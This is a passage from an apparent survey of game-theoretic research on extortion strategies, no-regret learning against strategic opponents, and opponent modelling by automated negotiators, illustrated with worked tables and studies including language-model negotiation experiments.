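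Hilbe, Hagel and Milinski (2016) found in *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* that a difference in power between the players can also lead to extortion. The programs in the 2014 and 2016 experiments also had an advantage because neither the prospect of a higher payoff nor prolonged resistance could make them change strategy.

### Extortioners among their own kind

Two extortioners playing each other earn only 1 each, because each one's surplus must be χ times the other's, which is possible only if both surpluses are zero. This is a serious weakness if successful strategies spread by imitation or inheritance, because extortioners then meet each other more often.

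We can compare the extortioner with χ = 3 to *win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last move after a payoff of 3 or 5 and switches after 0 or 1.

| | Earns against an extortioner | Earns against win-stay, lose-shift |
|---|---|---|
| Extortioner | 1.00 | 2.36 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 1.45 | 3.00 |

The extortioner outscores win-stay, lose-shift in every game between them, 2.36 to 1.45. But win-stay, lose-shift earns more than the extortioner does against either strategy, so it does better on average in any mixture of the two and takes over the population.

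Adami and Hintze (2012), in *Evolutionary instability of Zero Determinant strategies demonstrates that winning isn't everything*, found the same pattern for a rule that holds the other player's score at 2. Win-stay, lose-shift drove it to extinction from every starting mixture. They also found that zero-determinant players who recognise each other by some mark and cooperate among themselves can take over a population of constant defectors if they start as more than 20 percent of it. Adami and Hintze expect this advantage to be brief, because opponents will evolve ways to defeat the recognition.

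Extortioners do better among players who always cooperate. They earn 3.73 against these cooperators, who earn 3 against each other, so extortioners spread at first. They stop spreading once they make up four ninths of the population, when both types average 2.52. The cooperators can't drive them out, and they earn less than the 3 they would get if there were no extortioners.

Stewart and Plotkin (2013), in *From extortion to generosity, evolution in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, found that evolution favours generous zero-determinant strategies over extortionate ones, although generous strategies never outscore an opponent. In simulations by Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund, extortioners can break up a population of constant defectors, but win-stay, lose-shift then takes over. Extortion lasts only in very small populations, of about ten or fewer with the payoffs used in the simulations, where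 outscoring rivals matters more than earning a high payoff.

The result changes if the two sides come from separate populations, such as animals and the microbes living inside them, because extortioners then never play against members of their own population. Hilbe, Nowak and Sigmund simulated two such populations and varied how fast each adapted. When both adapted equally fast, neither could extort the other. When the microbes adapted faster, they gained at first, but the hosts eventually developed extortion strategies and took more than 90 percent of the surplus. The extortioners also have to resist switching to plain defection, which gives them an even higher payoff once their partners always cooperate.

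### Strategies that make extortion unprofitable

Press and Dyson held the extortioner fixed and let the other player adapt. Chen and Fu (2023), in *Outlearning extortioners*, reversed the roles and looked for fixed strategies against which an extortioner earns less as χ rises. They called these strategies *unbending*. One example is a generous player whose payoff always falls short of 3 by twice as much as its opponent's.

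 An extortioner who meets this player earns the following:

| Extortion factor χ | Extortioner earns | Generous player earns | Extortioner would earn from someone who always cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| close to 1 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 1.5 | 2.50 | 2.00 | 3.31 |
| 3 | 2.20 | 1.40 | 3.73 |
| 5 | 2.11 | 1.22 | 3.94 |

An extortioner earns the most from this generous player by lowering χ to 1, which gives both players 3. The generous player depends on the extortioner doing so. If χ stays at 3, the generous player earns 1.40 by holding out, less than the 1.91 it would earn by giving in.

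Chen and Fu (2023), in *Steering control of payoff-maximizing players in adaptive learning dynamics*, considered a player who responds only to the other's last move, in a game where cooperating costs *c* and gives the other player *b*. Against one class of unbending strategies, this player earns the most by always answering cooperation with cooperation, as long as *b* is at least 1.62 times *c*. Chen and Fu also let both sides adapt at different speeds. Unbending players could still bring about fair cooperation when they learned quickly, provided they stayed partly unbending.

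Some unbending strategies come from computer searches unrelated to extortion. One is *PSO Gambler*, which an optimisation algorithm produced for the prisoner's dilemma. In *Unbending strategies shepherd cooperation and suppress extortion in spatial populations* (2024), its long-run share of a structured population stays almost constant as extortioners raise χ.

### Learners that care about more than their own score

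A learner that adjusts its strategy to raise its own payoff is easy to extort, and two such learners also do badly with each other. McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022), in *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, simulated learners that try small random changes to their strategies. A *selfish* learner keeps changes that raise its own payoff. The alternative learner mostly keeps changes that raise the sum of the two players' payoffs when those payoffs are close, and changes that narrow the gap when they are far apart.

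In a game where cooperating costs 1 and gives the other player 2, only about 6 percent of pairs of selfish learners ended in mutual cooperation, and most of the rest ended in mutual defection. When the alternative learner replaced one selfish learner, most pairs cooperated. Payoffs are equal under mutual defection, so the alternative learner occasionally tries cooperating to raise the total. Its preference for equal payoffs keeps it from cooperating unconditionally, so it learns to reward the other player's cooperation. The selfish learner then learns that cooperating raises its own payoff.

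McAvoy and colleagues next had the learning rules compete. If the learners had fewer than about 20 opportunities to revise their strategies, selfish learning won. After about 60, the alternative rule could spread from a small minority and replace selfish learning. The alternative rule needed both of its aims, because learners that pursued only a high total payoff were exploited by selfish ones, and those that pursued only equality ended up with equal but low payoffs. Selfish learning survived in some other games, mainly those in which two selfish learners already reach the highest total payoff.

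This kind of learner also resembles the students in the 2014 experiment more closely than a selfish one does. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed the games against the two strong programs. The students' cooperation started at 31 percent. By the last three rounds, it had reached 85 percent against the generous program but only 33 percent against the extortioner. A selfish learner would have learned to cooperate with both. In their simulations, the alternative learner didn't cooperate fully with the extortioner, which lowers its payoff if the extortioner's rule never changes.

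### Agents that rediscover extortion

Software agents can learn to extort without being programmed to. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) trained agents to account for how their behaviour affects what the other player learns. Against naive learners, which improve their own reward without considering that the other player is also learning, these agents developed strategies much like Press and Dyson's, even when they started out always defecting. In a version with neural networks and a limited number of games, the agents first induced the naive learners to cooperate and then exploited them towards the end.

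When two of these extortioners then trained against each other, they learned to cooperate, because each one's rule rewarded the other for cooperating more. Learning-aware agents that trained only with each other from the start stayed in mutual defection. Those that trained in a group that also included naive learners learned to cooperate with each other, because the naive learners' responses taught them that their behaviour could change what others did.

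Meulemans and colleagues also tested the agents in a video game where players collect apples that grow only if someone cleans a nearby river. The learning-aware agents got the naive ones to do more of the cleaning. The naive agents still earned more than they did with partners trained with other methods, partly because players spent less time attacking each other.

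## What no-regret learning guarantees against a strategist

The learners that gave in to extortion changed their play in whatever direction raised their payoffs, with no guarantee of how well they would do. Computer scientists have designed learning rules with a guarantee, called *no regret*, that holds whatever the opponent does. In the demand game, this guarantee does not protect a learner from a *strategist*, a player who plans against it, because the learner can't keep the guarantee without giving in.

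### Regret, mean-based learning and swap regret

Write *a<sub>t</sub>* for the strategist's action in round *t*, *b<sub>t</sub>* for the learner's, and *u*(*a*, *b*) for what the learner earns. After *T* rounds the learner's regret is

$$\text{Regret} = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t).$$

The first sum is what the learner would have earned by playing a single action *b* in every round, against the moves the strategist made. A learner is *no-regret* if, against every possible opponent, its regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so its regret per round shrinks towards zero.

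Always choosing the action that would have earned the most so far does not achieve this. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, explains that an opponent who can predict each choice may be able to make it fail every time, so a no-regret rule has to randomise. A standard one is *exponential weights*. It chooses action *b* with a probability proportional to (1 + ε)<sup>*U<sub>b</sub>*/*h*</sup>, where *U<sub>b</sub>* is the total that *b* would have earned so far, *h* is the highest possible payoff and ε is the learning rate. With *k* actions and a suitable ε, the regret per round is at most

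$$2h\sqrt{\frac{\ln k}{T}}.$$

In the demand game, *h* and *k* are both 9, so the limit is 0.27 crowns a round over 10,000 rounds. Over 60 rounds, it is 3.4 crowns a round, which guarantees very little.

Exponential weights is a *mean-based* rule, which means that it almost always plays whatever has paid best so far. Formally, there is a small number γ, shrinking to zero as the game gets longer, such that

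$$P(b_t = b) \le \gamma \quad \text{whenever} \quad U_b < U_{b'} - \gamma T \ \text{ for some other action } b'.$$

An action that has fallen clearly behind another therefore gets almost no probability.

*Swap regret* is a stricter measure:

$$\text{Swap regret} = \max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\,u(a_t, \pi(b_t)) - u(a_t, b_t)\,\big].$$

Here π is any rule for replacing actions, such as "whenever I demanded 3, demand 5 instead". Low swap regret means the learner could not have gained much by replacing one of its actions in every round where it played that action.

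Suppose a learner demands 7 for 30 rounds while its opponent demands 3, then demands 3 for 30 rounds while its opponent demands 5. The learner earns 210 + 90 = 300 crowns. The best single demand, 5, would also have earned 300, so its regret is zero. But replacing every 3 with a 5 would have added 60 crowns, so its swap regret is 60.

### What a strategist can secure from any no-regret learner

Deng and colleagues proved that in a long enough game against a no-regret learner, the strategist can earn as close to its Stackelberg value per round as it likes. It plays a slightly altered Stackelberg strategy in every round and waits for the learner to find its best response. The alteration makes the response the strategist wants strictly the best for the learner. Without it, the learner might have several equally good responses and could settle on one that is worse for the strategist.

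Suppose every other response then earns the learner at least *c* less per round than the best response. A learner whose total regret is *R* can have chosen those responses in at most *R*/*c* rounds. Since *R* grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the share of rounds in which the learner chooses them shrinks toward zero as the game gets longer.

The alteration is possible as long as none of the learner's actions is *weakly dominated*, meaning that some mixture of its other actions always does at least as well. The demand game meets this condition, because each demand *b* is the only best response to a demand of 10 − *b*. The strategist does not need the alteration in this game, because the only best response to a demand of 9 is a demand of 1. If players could demand any amount, a strategist who demanded all 10 crowns would give the learner no incentive to concede, and one who demanded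 9.9 would give it only a weak incentive.

If a strategist always demands 9, as Littman and Stone's Bully would, each round in which the learner demands more than 1 adds exactly one crown to the learner's regret. The no-regret guarantee limits how often the learner can do this, so in a long game the strategist earns almost 9 crowns a round and the learner about 1.

The learner may take a long time to give in, and in a short game this slowness protects it better than its no-regret guarantee does. Exponential weights with the learning rate suited to 10,000 rounds would demand more than 1 crown in about 1,340 of those rounds, and the strategist would average 7.8 crowns a round. With the rate suited to 60 rounds, the learner would demand more than 1 crown in about 49 of them. The strategist would then earn only about 100 crowns by holding out, whereas demanding 5 from the same learner would earn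 about 255.

### Zero regret and a poor result

A learner that earns 1 a round against a strategist who always demands 9 has no regret, because no other demand would have earned more against those 9s. Regret doesn't account for whether the strategist would have demanded less if the learner had kept demanding 5.

A learner can also have zero regret and still earn much less than it could have against an opponent that doesn't react to its play. The learner with the stale model, which kept demanding 7 after its opponent had moved from 3 to 7, earned 210 crowns over the two halves of the game. In hindsight, 7 was the best single demand, and a constant 3 would have earned 180. The learner's regret is therefore zero, although it would have earned 300 by switching to 3 when the opponent moved to 7. Its swap regret is also zero, because it played only one action.

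According to *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018), ordinary regret is meaningful when the environment ignores the player, as the weather does, but has no natural interpretation when an opponent reacts. *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary* (2012) had proposed *policy regret* instead. It compares the learner's earnings with what a fixed action would have earned if the opponent had reacted to that action from the start:

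$$\text{Policy regret} = \max_b \sum_{t=1}^{T} u\big(a_t(b,\dots,b),\, b\big) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} u(a_t, b_t),$$

where *a<sub>t</sub>*(*b*, …, *b*) is what the opponent would have done in round *t* if the learner had played *b* in every earlier round.

Against the earlier opponent that starts at 5 and comes down by one after each clash, a learner that demands 5 for 60 rounds earns 300 crowns. It has zero regret, since the opponent also demands 5 throughout. If it had demanded 9 every round, it would have lost four rounds while the opponent came down to 1, then earned 9 in each of the other 56. That totals 504 crowns, so the policy regret of demanding 5 is 204.

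The 2012 paper also proved that no learner that sees only its own payoffs can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. One opponent might demand 9 forever if the learner's first demand is below 5, and 1 forever otherwise. Another might do the reverse. The learner can't tell them apart until it has made its first demand, which has already fixed all of the opponent's later demands. If the opponent reacts only to the last few rounds, a guarantee is possible, because the learner can repeat each action until the reaction settles. *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) studies opponents defined by this kind of limited memory.

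Policy regret does not help against a strategist who really is committed. If the strategist always demands 9, whatever the learner does, then demanding 1 minimises both policy regret and ordinary regret.

### Earning more than the Stackelberg value

Against a mean-based learner, a strategist can sometimes earn more than its Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues show this with a game in which the strategist chooses a row and the learner chooses a column. Each cell lists the strategist's payoff and then the learner's, and 0.1 stands for any small positive number.

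| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| **Bottom** | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The strategist gets a positive payoff only when it plays Bottom and the learner plays Right. But if it commits to Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best response is Mid, which gives the strategist −2. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, Right gives it an average payoff of at most 0, and Left always gives it 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

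Suppose the game lasts 1,000 rounds, and the strategist plays Top for the first 500 and Bottom for the rest. The learner always plays the column with the highest total payoff so far, starting with Left.

| After round | Total for Left | Total for Mid | Total for Right | Learner plays next | Strategist has earned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 50 | −500 | 0 | Left | 0 |
| 550 | 0 | −450 | 0 | Right | 0 |
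| 1,000 | −450 | 0 | 0 | (end) | 900 |

Mid builds up a large loss in the first half. It is the best response in every round of the second half, but its total takes all 500 of those rounds to recover. During that time the learner moves from Left to Right and stays there, and the strategist then collects 2 crowns a round. Over the whole game the strategist averages 0.9 crowns a round, which approaches 1 as the 0.1 shrinks and the game gets longer. The learner earns nothing overall, but it has no regret because it could not have earned more by playing any single column throughout.

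The strategist decides this whole schedule before the game and never responds to the learner. The same schedule works against every mean-based learner. It would look like a very crude fixed heuristic to an observer, but choosing it takes an accurate model of how the learner learns. To plan such a schedule, the strategist only has to track the learner's running totals, which the strategist's own moves determine.

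Hartline recounts how Braverman and colleagues found in 2018 that a seller can use a similar schedule to extract a mean-based buyer's whole surplus, which is more than the seller could earn by committing to the best fixed price. In the demand game, such schedules can't earn more than the Stackelberg value of 9 in the long run, because that is already the highest payoff anyone can get.

### What low swap regret prevents

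The learner in the three-column game played Right in 450 rounds, and the strategist chose Bottom in all of them. Mid would have earned the learner 1 crown in each, so the learner's swap regret is 450. Hartline explains that a learner with low swap regret in effect keeps a separate account for each action it plays. Such a learner would start a new account when it switched to Right, and Mid would soon look better in that account.

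Deng and colleagues proved that a strategist can't average more than its Stackelberg value in the long run against a no-swap-regret learner. The strategist's action frequencies over the rounds in which the learner played some action *b* form a mixed strategy. If swap regret is low, *b* must be close to a best response to that mixed strategy, so the strategist earned no more in those rounds than it could have by committing to it, and no commitment earns more than the Stackelberg value. The same limit applies against any no-regret learner if the learner has only two actions or the two players' payoffs always add up to the same amount.

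Any no-regret rule can be used to build a rule with low swap regret. The new rule needs more time, because its limit on regret per round is larger by a factor of √*k*, which is 3 in the demand game. Protection can also arrive slowly when the learner loses little by choosing an action that benefits the strategist. In one of Hartline's examples, the learner loses only, say, 0.01 by choosing the action that gives the strategist 1. The strategist's Stackelberg value is 0, but the strategist can average 0.5 a round while the learner's swap regret is still 0.005 a round.

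### What the strategist needs to know

So far the strategist has known the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, studied the case where it doesn't. They constructed two games that look the same to the strategist but differ in the learner's payoffs. Whatever the strategist does, some no-regret learner keeps the strategist's payoff well below its Stackelberg value in one of them. Such a learner can hide its payoffs while keeping its regret low enough to count as no-regret.

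A strategist that knows enough about how the learner updates can succeed by spending a small share of the game estimating the learner's payoffs, then committing to a strategy with some margin for error. However, *Learning Local Stackelberg Equilibria from Repeated Interactions with a Learning Agent* (2025) cites earlier work showing that the number of rounds needed can grow exponentially with the size of the game against mean-based learners that are slow to forget.

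According to *Leveraging Machine-Learned Advice in Strategic Interactions with No-Regret Learners* (Handina, Li and colleagues, 2026), a good enough prediction of the learner's behaviour reduces this to a manageable number in many games. But in general, a strategist that can't check the prediction can't guarantee itself both nearly the Stackelberg value when the prediction is accurate and no regret when it is wrong.

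*Is Knowledge Power?* (Ananthakrishnan, Haghtalab and colleagues, 2024) studies a related problem in which both players plan ahead. Each player chooses a learning algorithm, and the paper examines pairs of algorithms from which neither player would want to switch. There is always such a pair in which a player who knows the game fully gets its Stackelberg value. For a player who knows less, there sometimes isn't, however small the gap in knowledge. In the paper's example, the informed player does better by always behaving as though it were in the game whose outcome it prefers, so its actions stop revealing which game is being played. If neither player is fully informed, the one who starts out knowing less can come out ahead, for instance because its own payoffs reveal the game after a single round.

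This kind of protection benefits a buyer who keeps their highest acceptable price private, but not a learner in the demand game, because everybody knows that the learner's objective is to get as many crowns as it can.

### How hard the best schedule is to find

Even a strategist with full knowledge of the learner may be unable to work out its best schedule. *Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gives an efficient method for zero-sum games but shows that the exact problem is intractable in general against fictitious play. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) shows that the problem is also intractable against exponential weights, even for schedules that only have to come within a fixed loss per round of the best.

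*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) proves this for a much broader class of mean-based learners, and even for strategists who may randomise. All these results assume that P and NP differ, meaning that a large family of notoriously hard problems has no fast solution.

Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis built a game around a network of points, some of which are linked. The strategist can "activate" a point by spending rounds without reward to raise the learner's total for a matching action. It then "harvests" the point, earning a reward while the learner plays that action and its total falls back. If the strategist activates two linked points, the learner's total rises for an alarm action that gives the strategist no reward. Earning the most therefore requires a large set of points with no links between them, which is hard to find even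 approximately.

This hardness result gives a learner little protection. The hard games are artificial, and their size grows with the number of rounds. Efficient schedules exist for several kinds of auction and contract, and for games in which each side has two actions. The Stackelberg strategy is easy to compute when the payoffs are known, and in the demand game it requires no computation.

### Choosing how to learn

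The learner can also choose its learning rule with the strategist in mind. Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider (2025), in *Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents*, considered a learner that knows its own payoffs but has only a probability distribution over the opponent's. The learner announces its rule, and the opponent then plays whatever sequence of actions suits it best. They showed how to compute the best no-regret rule efficiently. Under this rule, the learner in effect proposes a pattern of play that suits both, and switches to learning with low swap regret if the opponent departs from it. Without the no-regret requirement, the best rule is harder to compute when the game is large and there are many types of opponent.

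An offer of this kind can't help a no-regret learner in the demand game. If the learner offers to demand 5 for as long as the strategist does, the strategist can refuse, demand 9, and wait for the fallback to bring the learner down to 1. In a long game, every no-regret learner can be exploited this way, including one with no swap regret. The strategist's advantage comes from committing to a high demand, and more complicated schedules don't increase it in this game.

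To do better, the learner has to give up the guarantee and be willing to lose rounds. If it stays at 5 against a constant 9, its regret grows by one crown a round for as long as the strategist holds out. The strategist loses the 9 crowns a round it would get if the learner gave in, or the 5 it would get from an even split.

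## What opponent models have been worth in negotiation experiments

In the demand game, each player knows that the other wants as many crowns as possible, so an opponent model only has to forecast the other side's next demand. Software negotiators usually bargain over several issues at once and don't know how much the other side cares about each of them. They can try to learn the other side's preferences as well as its behaviour, and researchers have measured how each kind of knowledge affects their payoffs.

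### What the other side wants and what it will do

Suppose a buyer and a supplier negotiate over price and delivery date, and each scores a deal from 0 to 1. Delivery counts for 0.7 of the buyer's score and price for 0.3, while the supplier has the opposite weights. Each scores 0.5 if they settle both issues halfway, but 0.7 if the supplier gets its preferred price and the buyer gets its preferred delivery date. The second deal is *Pareto efficient*, meaning that no other deal would be better for one side without being worse for the other.

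A buyer who knows the supplier's weights can find trades like this, and can ask for more if it knows how little the supplier will settle for. The table shows the buyer's score when it offers the least it thinks the supplier will accept.

| Supplier's score in the offer | Buyer's score if both issues are split in the same proportion | Buyer's score if the supplier gains only on price |
|---|---|---|
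| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.83 |

Knowing the supplier's preferences raises the buyer's score by 0.29 or 0.23 without lowering the supplier's. Knowing that the supplier will accept 0.4 instead of 0.5 raises the buyer's score by 0.10 or 0.04 and lowers the supplier's by 0.10. With a single issue, as in the demand game, there are no trades between issues, so an opponent model can only help by better forecasting what the opponent will do.

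### Standard rules for conceding

Researchers usually test negotiating agents against a few fixed heuristics. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) credits Faratin, Sierra and Jennings (1998) with rules for conceding as the deadline approaches and for responding to the other side's behaviour.

A time-based rule has a target, the lowest score it will accept at that moment, and lowers it as time runs out. If *t* runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, a common form is

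$$\text{target}(t) = 1 - t^{1/e},$$

where a larger *e* means earlier concessions. A rule with a small *e*, called *Boulware*, holds out until shortly before the deadline. One with a large *e* is a *conceder*. A *hardliner* concedes nothing, or almost nothing.

| Time used | Boulware (*e* = 0.2) | Linear (*e* = 1) | Conceder (*e* = 5) | Hardliner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.24 | 1 |
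| 50% | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 1 |
| 90% | 0.41 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 1 |

An agent that follows a mirroring rule concedes about as much as the other side just conceded, a bargaining version of tit for tat.

An agent can benefit from recognising its opponent's rule. It should wait against any time-based rule, as long as the value of a deal doesn't shrink too quickly, and accept whatever a hardliner offers. A mirroring rule concedes only in response to concessions, so the agent should concede in small steps.

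*Evaluating practical negotiating agents* (Baarslag, Fujita and colleagues, 2013) analysed the eight finalists of a 2011 competition, whose designers knew neither the opponents' strategies nor their preferences in advance. Each negotiation lasted up to three minutes and had between 3 and 390,625 possible deals. Against a linear conceder, an agent's score was closely related to how much it conceded, and the best agents exploited the conceder. The relation was weaker against a hardliner, because some agents accepted any deal they could get while others held out and scored zero. The most adaptive agents did reliably well against a range of opponents but did not necessarily win.

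### Finding a threshold

The simplest thing to learn about an opponent is the least it will accept. Zhong, Wu and Kimbrough (2002), in *Cooperative Agent Systems*, tested this kind of learning in the ultimatum game, where the responder can refuse the split it is offered. Their proposer tracked the average payoff of each offer. It usually repeated the offer with the highest average and occasionally tried another at random.

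When the responder accepted any offer of at least 40 out of 100, the proposer learned to offer 40. Given enough time, it also tracked a threshold that moved between 35 and 60 every two or three thousand games.

The proposer did less well when the threshold rotated through 40, 50 and 60 from one game to the next. It settled on offering 60 every time. This is the best single offer, but a proposer that knew the pattern would earn a quarter more:

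| Offer | Accepted | Proposer keeps, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Always 40 | One game in three | 20 |
| Always 50 | Two games in three | 33 |
| Always 60 | Every game | 40 |
| 40, 50 and 60 in step with the threshold | Every game | 50 |

An average hides this kind of pattern, as it did with the opponent that alternated between 3 and 7, so more games would not have helped. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the agent needed to remember at least one previous move.

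The results also depended on whether the responder could learn. When both players learned and neither remembered earlier games, the responder found that accepting always paid more than refusing, and the proposer ended up offering less than 10 out of 63. A responder with a fixed threshold of 40 got 40 out of 100 from the same kind of proposer. When both learners could remember their last action and the responder raised its threshold to match any offer it had accepted, offers settled at 55 or 56, for reasons that Zhong and colleagues left open.

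They also placed 20 learners among 90 players with fixed rules. The greedy players insisted on 70, the fair ones on 50 and the generous ones on 30, whether proposing or responding. Over 100 generations of 2,000 games, the fixed rules that earned more became more common. The table gives the average points at the end.

| | Learners meet only fixed rules | Learners also meet each other |
|---|---|---|
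| Learners | 40.1 | 30.2 |
| Greedy | 19.9 | 25.0 |
| Fair | 43.8 | 35.1 |
| Generous | 20.6 | 25.1 |

The learners earned much more than the greedy and generous players, but in both versions they earned less than a player who insisted on half. Learning was therefore useful to an agent that didn't know which fixed rule was good, but an agent that knew would have earned more by following that rule. Part of the shortfall came from the random offers the learners had to make to keep learning.

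More memory did not reliably help here. In a further test that mixed learners with and without memory, those without it earned 29.9 points and those that remembered one round earned 26.0. When the memory covered two rounds, learners without memory earned 29.0 and those with it earned 23.7. As in the demand game, a learner with memory has more estimates to fill in.

### Learning preferences from offers

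Agents that bargain over several issues can use the other side's offers to estimate what it wants. *Using opponent models for efficient negotiation* (2009) describes an early design that updated its beliefs about the opponent's preferences after each bid and used them to look for Pareto-efficient offers. It combined this search with a rule similar to tit for tat so that opponents could not exploit it.

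Later agents mostly use a simpler *frequency model*, which assumes that an opponent rarely changes its position on the issues that matter most to it and asks most often for the options it likes best. If a supplier has asked for a high price in all 20 of its offers but has named four different delivery dates, the model gives price more weight than delivery date.

Whether an opponent model helps also depends on how long it takes to compute. Many competitions limit negotiations by time instead of by number of offers, so an agent that spends longer calculating makes fewer offers. For this reason, *Measuring the performance of online opponent models in automated bilateral negotiation* (Baarslag, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2012) compares modelling techniques in real-time negotiations and examines when they are beneficial.

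*Opponent Modeling in Automated Bilateral Negotiation* (Pocola, 2022) summarises a larger comparison that Baarslag and others published in 2013. The best frequency model was close to perfectly accurate, while the best Bayesian model was only about half as accurate. An agent's results improved roughly in proportion to its model's accuracy, given a suitable measure of accuracy. Since the best models were already nearly accurate, little further improvement was possible.

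In the same comparison, most models became accurate quickly and then got worse towards the end of a negotiation, because the opponent had started to concede and its offers no longer showed what it liked best. If a supplier asks for delivery in a month 10 times and then gives in and offers delivery in a week 20 times, a frequency model will wrongly estimate that the supplier prefers a week.

Pocola tested this against the four time-based rules, with 500 negotiations for each comparison. He measured accuracy as the correlation between the estimated and true values of all possible deals. His models were a frequency model and two versions of a simple learning method that adjusts its estimates after each offer. The first version treated every offer as the opponent's favourite, as frequency models do. The second was given each offer's true value to the opponent, which no real negotiator would know.

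All three models did equally well against the hardliner, whose offers really are its favourites. Against the conceder, they were about equally accurate for the first 30 offers. After that, the two models that treated every offer as a favourite became less accurate, and the learning version fell to zero. The model that knew the true value of each offer stayed accurate. Against the Boulware rule, all three remained nearly perfect even though it began to concede after about 50 offers, probably because by then they had already seen many offers close to its favourites.

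An agent therefore can't fully separate the two kinds of learning. To infer an opponent's preferences from its offers, the agent needs some idea of how fast the opponent is conceding.

### Knowing the priorities and not profiting

*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, the source of the earlier finding that better-informed language models concede more for little in return, reports an experiment in which some agents were given the other side's preferences and didn't have to estimate them. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery, warranty and colour. In some conditions, one or both received a ranked summary of the other's priorities. Each condition had 100 negotiations, scored from 0 for a deal no better than walking away to 1 for an ideal deal.

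| Who knows the other's priorities | Buyer's score | Seller's score | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 13% |
| Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 12% |
| Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 14% |

When only the seller was informed, the buyer gained 0.069 and the seller lost 0.044. The standard errors are between 0.012 and 0.019, so the buyer's gain is unlikely to be due to chance, but the seller's loss could be. Informing only the buyer barely affected either side.

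The models had understood the information. Halfway through a negotiation, informed buyers were right about more than 70 percent of the priorities they attributed to the seller in their reasoning. Sellers then tended to move towards what they believed the buyer wanted without asking for something they valued in return. The final price depended much more on the first price either side named than on how much either of them cared about price.

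The researchers also tried requiring both models to state, before every offer, what they would give up and what they wanted in return. Among informed pairs, this brought deals no closer to Pareto efficiency, and the share of negotiations that failed rose from 13 to 20 percent. Knowing both sides' priorities did make deals more efficient, but most of the gain went to the buyer, whoever had the information.

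A programmed negotiator can avoid the seller's mistake. It can fix the score it wants, list the offers that reach this score, and choose the one its model rates best for the other side. It can then please the other side without lowering its own score. The language models had no such procedure. They modelled their opponents accurately but did not use those models to choose among offers that were equally good for themselves.

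### Learning how the other side concedes

In his Delft bachelor's thesis, *Learning a Latent Representation of the Opponent in Automated Negotiation*, Gaghi tried to learn opponents' behaviour instead of their preferences. He used reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's choices towards those that have brought higher rewards. The agent tracked the time left, how much more or less it had conceded than its opponent, and a number meant to describe how the opponent concedes. It saved this number for their next meeting.

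Gaghi trained the agent for an hour, about 1,500 negotiations, against 17 opponents. He then tested it against nine new opponents, in 50 negotiations each. For comparison, a time-based conceding rule faced the same nine. The agent scored higher than the rule against six of them. Its average score over all nine was 0.89, compared with 0.86 for the rule.

The agent kept a small gain when its opponents changed, but more of its negotiations failed. In its worst matchup, it reached a deal in 78 percent of negotiations, while the rule reached one in 94 percent and scored higher. The agent had learned to hold out when its opponent did, so Gaghi expects it to do badly against hardliners.

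The saved number may not have contributed anything. The agent did no better in its fiftieth negotiation with an opponent than in its first, and the number hardly changed between meetings. It changed within each negotiation, which suggests it was not simply a measure of how the opponent concedes. Gaghi's other trained agent, which looked only at the last three offers, averaged 0.59 and scored lower than the time-based rule against all nine opponents. But that agent also searched for offers less thoroughly, so its result doesn't show the value of modelling concessions either.

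### A league where agents remember their opponents

The clearest evidence on learning how an opponent behaves comes from a 2022 competition, which Renting (2025) analyses in *Learning in automated negotiation*. Nineteen agents met each of their opponents 50 times. They knew which opponent they were facing and could save notes between meetings. Every meeting had new issues and preferences for both sides, so agents could use their notes to learn only an opponent's behaviour. They could still estimate preferences within each negotiation, with or without notes.

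Eleven of the agents, including the top four, learned between meetings. Those eleven had an average individual score of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for the other eight, where 1 is an agent's best possible deal and 0 means no deal. The gap might exist only because better designers chose to include learning, so Renting ran the tournament again and erased the agents' notes after every negotiation.

| Agent | Place with notes | Place without notes |
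|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 1 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 3 | 17 |
| SuperAgent | 4 | 2 |
| AgentFO2 | 9 | 5 |
| SmartAgent | 19 | 8 |

The winning agent would have won without learning about its opponents, and learning seems to have hurt SmartAgent badly. DreamTeam109Agent gained the most from learning. It starts by accepting only the small share of deals that are best for itself, and accepts a larger share from opponents against which it has scored poorly. It also records how fast each opponent responds, so that it can tell when the last round is coming and accept the current offer.

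DreamTeam109Agent therefore learned largely when to give way. This brought it deals it would otherwise have missed, but rewarded the opponents that had held out. Renting notes that the scores of agents without any learning also changed when others could learn, because their opponents had become better at reaching deals with them. The jump from 17th to 3rd place also overstates the value of learning, because an agent designed to start tough and soften later does badly if it has to start afresh each time, and its designers could have written a better fixed rule for single meetings.

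The advantage of learning also depended on the opponents. One of the agents without an opponent model was *MiCRO*, a mirroring rule that Dave de Jonge had proposed. It ranks all possible deals by their value to itself and offers the best one first. Each time the opponent makes a new offer, MiCRO offers the next deal on its list. If the opponent repeats an old offer, MiCRO repeats one too. It accepts any offer that is at least as good for it as the deal it would propose next.

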